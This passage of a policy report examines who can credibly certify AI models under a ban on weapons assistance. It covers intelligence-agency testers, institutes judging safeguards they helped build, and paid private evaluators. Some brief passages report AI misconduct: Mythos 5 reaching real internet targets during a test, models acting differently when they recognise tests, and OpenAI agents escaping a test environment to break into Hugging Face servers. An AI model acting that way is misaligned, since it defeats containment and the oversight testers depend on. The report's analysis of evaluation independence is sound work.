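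The incident reflects badly on AISI's containment. A certifier would routinely hold powerful models with their safeguards removed, so a careless one could cause the harm that the ban is meant to prevent. There is little reason to think that a smaller institute would have done better. But AISI published a detailed account of its failure when no law required it to, which is fairly good evidence of its candour.

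The technical paper also does not establish how far Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real. If the model mistook the whole internet for part of the exercise, then recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better, and testers could judge it to be better or worse behaved than it is.

Cutting the test network off from the internet would have prevented the incident, but it would have made the test somewhat less realistic, since real attackers look things up and download tools as they go. For models without safeguards, that tradeoff seems worthwhile. Testers could copy the websites and software an attacker would need onto the closed network and list in the finding what they left out.

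## Can a certifier depend on defence and intelligence agencies for weapons expertise?

A civilian institute can't judge every kind of weapons uplift alone, because some of the knowledge it needs is secret and held by weapons laboratories and intelligence services. It can use their expertise and stay independent, as arms control inspectors have done for decades. But the United States has put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities, even though civilian testers need less help in that field than in any other and the agency has the most to gain from the decision.

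### What is secret, and who knows it

Secrecy is strictest for nuclear weapons. The US government holds that information about their design is classified from the moment anyone writes it down, even a private person working from public sources. A tester therefore needs a security clearance to know whether a model's answer is right, and an official who told a developer which answers were right would reveal classified information.

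Expertise in biology and chemistry is more open, since universities employ many virologists and chemists. But governments keep secret most of what old weapons programmes learned about storing and spreading an agent, and most of what intelligence services know about failed plots. Failed plots matter because a model that helps with the step where earlier plotters got stuck is much more dangerous than one that helps with an easy step.

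In cybersecurity, private companies employ many skilled hackers, and any competent tester can see whether an attack on a practice network worked. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### Britain's ties

The government gave AISI new partners when it renamed the institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that these partners would include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which belongs to the Ministry of Defence and studies chemical and biological agents at Porton Down. AISI would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

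AISI's ties to defence and intelligence agencies extend to its staff. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* requires Developed Vetting, Britain's clearance for regular work with top secret material. Applicants for this clearance typically need about ten years' residence in the country. Experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence is an advantage. According to the advertisement, the team will work more deeply with the security services than ever before.

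GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board that the UK government set up for AISI's predecessor in 2023. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to run AISI in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen AISI's links with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, although AISI's website still lists him as interim director. AISI has no publicly known rule against such returns, like the no-return rule at Japan's nuclear regulator. The new director is Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

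AISI still runs its own tests and writes its own findings. But it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, The Star reports, so outsiders can't tell how much its partners contribute.

### The American agencies take the lead

CAISI's interagency taskforce, TRAINS, began in 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments. Nuclear questions go to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads and oversees the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The NNSA also helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Under President Biden's 2024 memorandum, CAISI, a civilian body, was the main contact for developers, and the security agencies ran secret tests in their own fields.

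By May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) reported that the administration seemed to prefer the intelligence agencies. The June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), then gave the National Security Agency (NSA) final authority over the classified cyber benchmark. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of the bodies that the security agencies must consult in setting up the process.

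The order says that the agencies will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but its wording leaves some doubt about who decides this. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) reads the order as giving that power to the NSA's director. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) points out that a developer may never learn its own result, and quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complaining of a benchmark "you can't see or contest". A foreign government would have even less claim to see the result.

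In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which is the force's most important tester.

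The NSA's role also goes beyond the published order. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency sometimes slows the release of models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei largely approves, but can't explain why officials keep this secret. Other states can learn from a certifier's refusal only if the certifier gives its reasons.

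### Agencies that use what they test

The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects American systems. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." The agency wants them for its own work as well as for testing.

The NSA was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The general who heads the NSA also heads Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA had access to Mythos in April but the civilian agency that defends American government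 networks did not.

This conflict of interest could bias a finding in either direction. An agency might exaggerate a model's abilities to keep it off the market, or clear it to stay on good terms with the developer. Outsiders can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

The agencies may also test for the wrong harm. In August, officials told developers that reviews would check whether new models could help make biological weapons or break into classified American systems and nuclear communications. The reviews may therefore cover more than the order's cyber benchmark, but the computer networks that officials mentioned are all American. An uplift ban would also have to protect networks in other countries, such as those of a hospital in Brazil.

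In Britain, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raised a similar worry about AISI's partnership with Dstl. She warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear models for military use before they were ready.

### Findings that stay secret

An agency may hold back a finding to protect an informant or a hacking method. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only in 2017, after someone stole its hacking tool. Attackers then used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If an AI model found a flaw that the NSA was using, an honest public finding would warn the NSA's targets.

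Secrecy can also be responsible. Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that this stayed secret for months, and that the NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. Immediate disclosure might have helped attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether an agency is delaying disclosure to protect the public or to preserve its own advantage.

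### Evidence that other states can't check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons. The United States therefore couldn't safely show Japan or South Korea its most sensitive nuclear test questions. A Japanese institute would have to ask a nuclear-armed ally whether a Japanese model made it easier to build nuclear weapons, and take the answer on trust.

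NIST has trusted the NSA on cryptography before, with mixed results. In the 1970s the NSA changed the design of a public cipher without explaining why. Many critics suspected a back door, but around 1990 academics found that the changes had strengthened the cipher against a method of attack that the public hadn't known about. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator from the NSA. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the generator had a back door, and NIST withdrew it. NIST's outside advisers concluded that it needed enough cryptographers of its own to reject the NSA's advice when necessary.

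Secret results can also get garbled. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. But according to Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. A foreign government can't check either account.

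### Testers who look like spies

In the 1990s, the UN searched Iraq for banned weapons using inspectors on loan from governments. Iraq accused them of spying, and in 1999 American officials admitted that US agents had worked undercover on the teams. That year the UN replaced the inspectorate with one that employed its own staff.

AI testers would meet the same suspicion if states checked each other's models. Kyle wants AISI to test models wherever they come from and to share its research with Britain's allies. In April, Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through AISI. This may be proper, but a Chinese developer would reasonably assume that any model it gave AISI would be shared with GCHQ.

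### Why a certifier still needs them

VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models seems overstated for cyber, given what AISI has done with a much smaller staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of advanced chips had made it harder for the CIA and the NSA to test or use the newest models on classified networks. For nuclear weapons, though, a certifier has no real alternative to the weapons laboratories.

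Fear of terrorism also gives most governments a reason to want honest biological tests. The exception is a state with a secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union ran a huge one after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, so many of the people best qualified to run such tests would have been working in the weapons programme.

| Field | Help a civilian certifier needs | Do the agencies want the ability themselves? |
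|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Nearly total | Nuclear powers have it already and want to stop others getting it |
| Radiological | Some, mainly on materials and past plots | Generally no |
| Biological and chemical | Some, mainly on storage, spread and past plots | No, unless the state is breaking the conventions |
| Cyber | Little, except on secret or heavily defended networks | Yes, and they use it routinely |

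A civilian certifier should therefore rely on the agencies most for nuclear tests and least for cyber. The American order does nearly the opposite.

### Secret expertise behind an open verdict

Arms control inspectors have long used weapons laboratories without letting them decide the result. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Dstl identified a Novichok nerve agent. Its chief executive said publicly that the laboratory had not established where the poison was made, and that the government had used other sources to blame Russia. International chemical weapons inspectors then took their own samples, and laboratories they had approved confirmed Dstl's identification. Their public summary left out the poison's name and structure, but every member state could read both in the full report. The inspectors did not say who was to blame, and Russia still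 denied responsibility.

The IAEA wipes surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton swabs and sends the swabs to laboratories in several countries, including some laboratories that belong to weapons programmes. It labels the swabs with code numbers so that the laboratories don't know where each one came from. The laboratories report their findings to the IAEA, which draws the conclusion.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from warheads without revealing the warheads' design. An "information barrier" turned the detector's secret measurements into a green or red light. The parties planned to agree on the test in advance, for example whether a container held more than a set mass of plutonium. The system never went into regular use, partly because each side needed proof that the other hadn't rigged the equipment. Only the measurements were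 secret in this system, whereas the NSA's benchmark also has a secret threshold.

### Keeping the judgement independent

A certifier could adapt these methods to AI models:

1. **The certifier runs the model.** The agency writes the secret questions and marks the answers. The certifier's cleared staff put the questions to the model on a secure system and mix its answers with those of older models and human experts. The agency then never holds the model and can't easily favour a particular company, though a model's writing style may give it away.
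2. **Testing stays separate from use.** The law forbids the agency to use anything it learns from a test in its own operations. If it wants the model for espionage, it signs a separate contract and tells the certifier.
3. **The threshold is public.** States agree on it before any test, even if the questions stay secret.
4. **The certifier signs the finding.** It employs enough experts to challenge the agency's marks. If the agency withholds them, the certifier publishes that the test is incomplete and issues no certificate.
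5. **A second laboratory marks a sample.** Britain and the United States could do this for each other even on nuclear questions, because a 1958 agreement lets them share weapons information.

AISI could adopt most of this without a new law, but a legal ban on operational use would need one. In the United States, the president would have to amend the June order or Congress would have to override it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have asked Clayton to make sure CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories can test models independently, alongside qualified outside testers. Their proposal would at least end the reliance on a single agency.

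Test scores from British and American laboratories would not convince China. For rival governments, the agencies could help civilian scientists write an open test that uses harmless stand-in tasks. The agencies would then check it once against the secret test by running a range of older models on both. If both tests ranked the models in the same order, foreign governments could run the open test themselves on each new model. They would still have to trust the original comparison, and developers would find an open test easier to game. States could make gaming harder by jointly writing new questions for each round and releasing them only afterwards.

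## Can a government body judge safeguards it helped to build?

A government body that looks for weaknesses in a developer's safeguards can still judge them fairly later, but its verdict is much harder to trust if it helped to design them. AISI, CAISI and the American nuclear weapons agency have all helped developers improve their safeguards, and under a ban on AI weapons assistance they might have to tell foreign governments that those safeguards are good enough. Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because audit firms also sell advice to the companies whose accounts they check.

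### Five threats to independence

The *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants [IESBA], 2025) lists five threats to an auditor's independence. All five could arise at an AI institute.

| Threat | What could go wrong in an audit | How it could arise at an AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor gains from a particular result | The institute needs the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model |
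| Self-review | The auditor judges work that it or a colleague did earlier | The institute certifies a filter it helped to design |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position | The institute also lobbies foreign governments for its country's developers |
| Familiarity | The auditor grows too sympathetic after a long or close relationship | Testers work with the same engineers for years |
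| Intimidation | Pressure deters the auditor from being objective | Officials dismiss a director over an unwelcome finding |

The code requires auditors to be independent in mind, which means judging without improper influence, and in appearance, which means avoiding anything that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt their objectivity. An institute could easily have the first without the second, because the outsider it has to satisfy is a foreign government, and a rival government is unlikely to assume that the institute is objective.

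### When auditors check their own work

A self-review threat can exist even when the reviewer is honest and has no financial interest in the result. Someone who overlooked a problem while designing a system may well overlook it again while checking the system.

Before an audit firm sells a client another service, the code requires it to consider whether the results might affect the accounts or the controls that keep them accurate, and whether the audit team might then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. If both are possible and the client is a "public interest entity", such as a listed company or a bank, the code bans the service, whatever precautions the firm takes. IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) introduced this general ban, which ICAEW, an English accountancy body, singled out as particularly significant.

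Auditors may still advise these clients on matters that come up during the audit. For example, they can recommend a fix for a weak financial control, as long as the company's managers decide whether to make it. The code allows more advice to other clients. The firm can have separate staff give the advice, or have someone who took no part in it review the work.

Certifying an AI safeguard resembles the work covered by a different part of the IESBA code, on assurance about things other than accounts. In that part, IESBA recognises a self-review threat when a firm designs or maintains a client's IT controls and then reports on them, but does not ban the practice outright. The firm can reduce the threat by using separate staff or an outside reviewer, and must change or refuse the work if that isn't enough. If the report goes to an industry's statutory regulator, IESBA encourages the firm to tell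 the regulator about the threat.

The accountants' rules would not automatically disqualify an institute that had helped build a safeguard. But the stricter rule seems the better model, because a certificate that protects other countries from weapons matters at least as much as a bank's accounts.

American law also strictly limits the other work auditors can do for the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Its rules, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, forbid a listed company's auditor to sell it eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. The audit regulator can add others. Services that aren't banned, such as tax advice, generally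 need approval from the company's audit committee, and the company must disclose that approval to investors. The partner in charge of the audit must also hand over to another partner after five years.

### Do other services make audits worse?

Research gives little support for the ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit, if the aim is to make audits more accurate. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, reviewed 124 studies and found no clear evidence that selling other services lowers the actual quality of audits. Of the 14 studies that looked at how often auditors qualified their opinion of a company's accounts, for example, six found lower quality where the auditor earned more from other services, six found no significant effect, one found slightly higher quality and one had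 mixed results.

One explanation is that advisers learn things about a company that help them audit it. Quick and colleagues point out that the measure is also ambiguous, because good advice may fix a problem before the audit and leave the auditor with less to object to. Similarly, if an AI institute helped a developer and then passed its model, the institute might have been too lenient or the safeguards might have improved.

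In *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested the ban more directly. They compared American companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. They found no significant link between corrections and auditors' fees for designing information systems or for internal audit, although Congress banned both services. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had to correct their accounts less often. Higher fees for unspecified other services were associated with more corrections.

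Some evidence points the other way. In the early 2000s, companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign that managers have manipulated the figures. Auditors also seem to judge a client less risky after their own firm has designed the client's financial systems, though that may be a sensible response to better systems.

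The findings on trust are clearer. Most of the studies in the review that measured how people perceive audits found that people had less confidence in them when auditors also provided other services. After the European Union capped auditors' fees for other services at 70% of their average audit fees, companies' audit committees thought that limits on such services had helped independence more than quality, according to ECMI, a research institute on capital markets.

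This loss of confidence may be the more serious harm for a certifier. A developer can still use an accurate report that nobody else believes, but the main purpose of a certificate is to convince foreign governments.

### The nuclear classifier

The clearest AI case involves the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency. It began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It then helped Anthropic build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025.

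As Anthropic describes the work, the NNSA drew on a year of testing to write a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To avoid using customers' conversations, the company then wrote artificial test prompts based on NNSA examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's answers, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

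The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. If there were 300 prompts in all, those figures imply that only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3% or 4%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, though a later step in Anthropic's monitoring recognised them as harmless. For a weapons ban, it matters more that the classifier missed about one in twenty harmful prompts. Anthropic says that the test used clear examples, whereas a determined user would disguise the request.

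The NNSA has not certified the classifier, so it has not yet formally judged its own work. If it did certify the classifier, the answer to both of the code's questions would be yes, because its list is part of the safeguard and its testers would probably use the same list to decide what counts as dangerous. If a warning sign were missing from the list, it would probably be missing from the test prompts too, and the classifier would score well despite the gap.

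The problem could also spread to other developers, because Anthropic offered to share the approach with them through an industry body. If they all adopt it, the NNSA will have helped design the nuclear safeguards on every leading American model. The NNSA's parent, the Energy Department, has a wider partnership with Anthropic on using Claude in scientific research, which may add a self-interest threat.

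### How AISI and CAISI help developers

The two institutes have mostly found flaws for developers to repair. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI tested its biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. AISI saw unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, rule enforcement and filter training, and AISI tested again. The teams met about once a week. CAISI separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

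Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's misuse filters, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one finding led the company to redesign the underlying system instead of just patching the flaw. The teams were in contact every day at critical times. The institutes also advised Anthropic on where its own risk assessment needed more evidence.

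This help is part of the institutes' job. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments and to help developers strengthen their systems. NIST likewise describes CAISI as assisting American developers. OpenAI now wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. That would make the company's adviser its official examiner as well.

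OpenAI reported on its website that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. They probably had, but AISI was judging safeguards it had spent months helping to improve.

### Finding, advising and designing

A certifier has to find flaws, and reporting them to the developer does not compromise it. An institute that reports a successful attack and later repeats it is checking the developer's repair, but an institute that designs the repair is checking its own work. Advice falls in between, and how specific it is matters a lot. Telling a developer that its filter is weak on long conversations leaves the developer to find a solution, whereas specifying a threshold and warning signs largely supplies one.

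A certifier is reviewing its own work if it cannot fail a safeguard without admitting that its earlier work on that safeguard was wrong.

| Role | Example | Would a later certificate be self-review? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | CAISI's reports on ChatGPT Agent | No |
| Advising on a repair | Probably some of the regular meetings between institutes and developers | Yes, if the safeguard depends on specific advice |
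| Designing the repair | The NNSA's list of warning signs | Yes |

Most of what AISI and CAISI have described passes this test, though outsiders can't see how specific their advice was in the meetings.

Repeated testing creates another problem, even if the institute never offers advice. OpenAI improved its monitoring using attacks that AISI had found, and measured its progress against the same attacks. A safeguard tuned to one team's methods tends to do well when that team tests it again, so the result may overstate how well it resists other attackers. The final test therefore needs attackers who use different methods.

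An institute that helped repair a model's filter is reviewing its own work only when it judges the model's safeguards. It can still fairly judge what the model can do with the filter off. But the best models now beat experts on many tests of weapons-related knowledge, so certifying those models would probably have to depend on their safeguards.

### Should the institutes stop helping?

AISI would be making a mistake if it stopped helping developers improve their safeguards. If it found a way to get weapons advice out of a public model and kept quiet to protect its independence, people could die. Developers also share more when they get help in return. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI found some failures only because it had tools and information that real attackers lack. An institute that never worked closely with developers would know less about how safeguards fail and would probably write worse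 tests.

The ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit also does less harm than a similar ban would do here, because a company can buy that advice from another firm, while no private company can replace the NNSA on nuclear weapons.

Still, the benefits come mostly from finding flaws and explaining them. Developers have plenty of engineers who can design the fixes, so outside the nuclear field, institutes could give up design work and lose little. AISI has kept reporting that it can break the safeguards of every system it tests, so close contact with developers does not seem to have made it reluctant to report failure, though this may not reassure a foreign government that distrusts Britain.

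### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the institutes could start now. Each certificate could list the institute's past work on the safeguard, including the number of flaws it reported, any specific advice it gave and whether the people who gave that advice took part in the verdict. None of this requires describing the attacks. At present most of the public detail comes from the companies, and AISI's short post refers readers to their websites. Disclosure doesn't remove bias, but it would help other governments decide which findings to check first.

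Separate teams for advising and certifying would help more. AISI is probably big enough to do this, but CAISI would find it hard. Quick and colleagues note that British regulators have required the four biggest accounting firms to run their audit work separately from their other services. But two teams in one institute would still share a director, who would be embarrassed if the certifiers rejected a safeguard that the advisers had spent a year improving.

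Under the U.S. Code, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. An AI institute could similarly bar testers from judging safeguards they had advised on. Fixed waiting periods work well for people but less well for safeguards, because developers may keep the same filter design for years even though they release models every few months. The bar should therefore last as long as the design is in use.

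The strongest remedy is to have a second institute give the final verdict. Under the accounting code, if a company becomes a public interest entity after its auditor has provided services that auditors of such entities may not provide, another firm can review or redo the affected work. A treaty could require the same for any safeguard that a certifier helped design before the ban took effect.

Britain and the United States are the obvious partners for dividing this work, but AISI and CAISI have already worked on the same safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. In future, AISI could help American developers fix their safeguards while CAISI stayed out until the final test. CAISI would know less about the safeguards it judged, and the arrangement would fail whenever the US government cut off AISI's access, as it did in September. Institutes in Japan or South Korea would be new to the safeguards,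 but they would need more money and much deeper access than they have now.

The best candidate to judge nuclear safeguards is Britain's weapons laboratory, which can already exchange secret design information with its American counterparts. It should write its own list of warning signs before it sees the NNSA's, because otherwise it would probably repeat the NNSA's omissions.

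## Can private evaluators paid by governments and developers be relied on?

Private evaluators can produce good evidence about a model, but a certificate shouldn't rest on their word if developers choose them, pay them or decide what they see. The institutes already hire outside firms for tests they can't staff themselves, and three of the four recent American proposals would give these firms a much bigger role. The best evidence on how to keep evaluators honest comes from audits of polluting factories in India.

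### Who the evaluators are

A fairly small group of organisations does most of the outside testing for weapons, cyber and related risks.

| Evaluator | What it is | Where its money comes from | Known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | American nonprofit | Mostly donations | Risk reviews at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| Apollo Research | London research group | Grants and client fees | Tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for deception |
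| Irregular | Security company | Investors and client fees | Cyber tests for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| SecureBio | American nonprofit | Mostly grants | Biology tests for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| RAND | American nonprofit | Mostly US government contracts | AISI's trial of cyber uplift |
| Deloitte | Accounting and consulting firm | Client fees | Biology tests for Anthropic |

Several private evaluators have worked for both governments and developers. METR, Apollo and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy whose business Deloitte bought in 2024, all worked with the British taskforce that became AISI, and all three have tested models for developers. An evaluator that already knows a model may well test it better. But if an institute hires a firm to check a model that the firm has already cleared for the developer, the firm is reviewing its own work, which auditors call a self-review threat,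 and it may also lose the developer as a client.

The developer almost always decides whether an evaluator can see an unreleased model, whoever pays for the evaluation. Most of the contracts are private, so it is harder to find out who can veto publication. METR, which is unusually open about its terms, disclosed that when it tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Evaluators' findings often appear only as summaries in a developer's own safety documents, so readers can't tell what the developer left out.

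Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's chosen evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which has trained thousands of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models and sells services built on them. Deloitte has given Claude to its own workforce. Both firms are large enough to survive without Anthropic, so they may well meet these criteria. But an Accenture team that wrote a damaging report on Claude would make it harder for their colleagues to sell services built on it.

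### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A developer that finds an evaluator too strict can hire a more lenient one for its next model. Evaluators know this and may soften a report even if nobody bribes or asks them to.

The same problem arose in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a court ruled in 1996 that heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify teams that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told researchers that an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

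Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly put half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
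3. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. So the false reports under the old system came mainly from its incentives, not from a shortage of honest auditors.

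### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had accreditation, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence, but nearly a third of audits were still false. Lawmakers should be wary of schemes that offer only those protections. Both the July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would leave developers paying their evaluators. Anthropic's draft would ban fees that depend on the result, but that wouldn't have helped much in Gujarat, where auditors mainly worried about losing the next contract.

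Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Still, a simple calculation suggests why rechecks matter. Let g be what an evaluator gains from a lenient report, mainly future work from the same developer, and L what it loses if someone exposes the report. If an independent team rechecks a share q of its reports and detects leniency with probability d, being lenient pays when

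g > q × d × L

If a fifth of reports are rechecked, as in Gujarat, and rechecks always detect leniency, the penalty must be at least five times the gain from a lenient report to deter it. If rechecks catch only half of the lenient reports they examine, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain. Losing its licence would probably cost an evaluator more than that, but a regulator with only half a dozen evaluators may not want to lose one. In 2005 American prosecutors settled a tax shelter case with the accounting firm KPMG rather than go to trial, reportedly because they feared destroying another big auditor after Arthur Andersen's collapse.

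AI tests are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions. A second team can rerun a question set or a hacking task on a saved copy of the same model in a few days, but repeating a laboratory trial would take months and require a new group of novices. An AI evaluator can also please a client without inventing a number, by ending its search for dangerous abilities a week early and truthfully reporting that it found none. The second team would therefore have to look for abilities the first team missed as well as check the scores it reported.

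Gujarat's regulator also wanted accurate readings, but under an uplift ban, the government that runs the central fund might prefer a false certificate. Assigning evaluators at random wouldn't stop it from rewriting their findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has criticised Anthropic several times and kept its access, which counts against the simplest version of the incentive argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that people hadn't given them. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and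 weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For this review, METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not examine the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions. This speaks well of both organisations. But when a developer holds a veto, only the reviews it accepts are published, and a foreign government can't know whether it blocked others.

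On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

Anthropic used that right heavily in METR's next study, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This is better than a silent deletion, but readers still see little of the reasoning behind the conclusions. Weapons tests would probably have the same problem, since the most informative evidence is often the most dangerous to publish.

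In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and judged the company's evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from July had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. But in both reviews, as in October's, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low. It may have been right each time. Nobody has yet seen how a developer would treat METR if it concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

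Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's reviews are good evidence that its staff can be blunt with people they know, but Gyges is clearly right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

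### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

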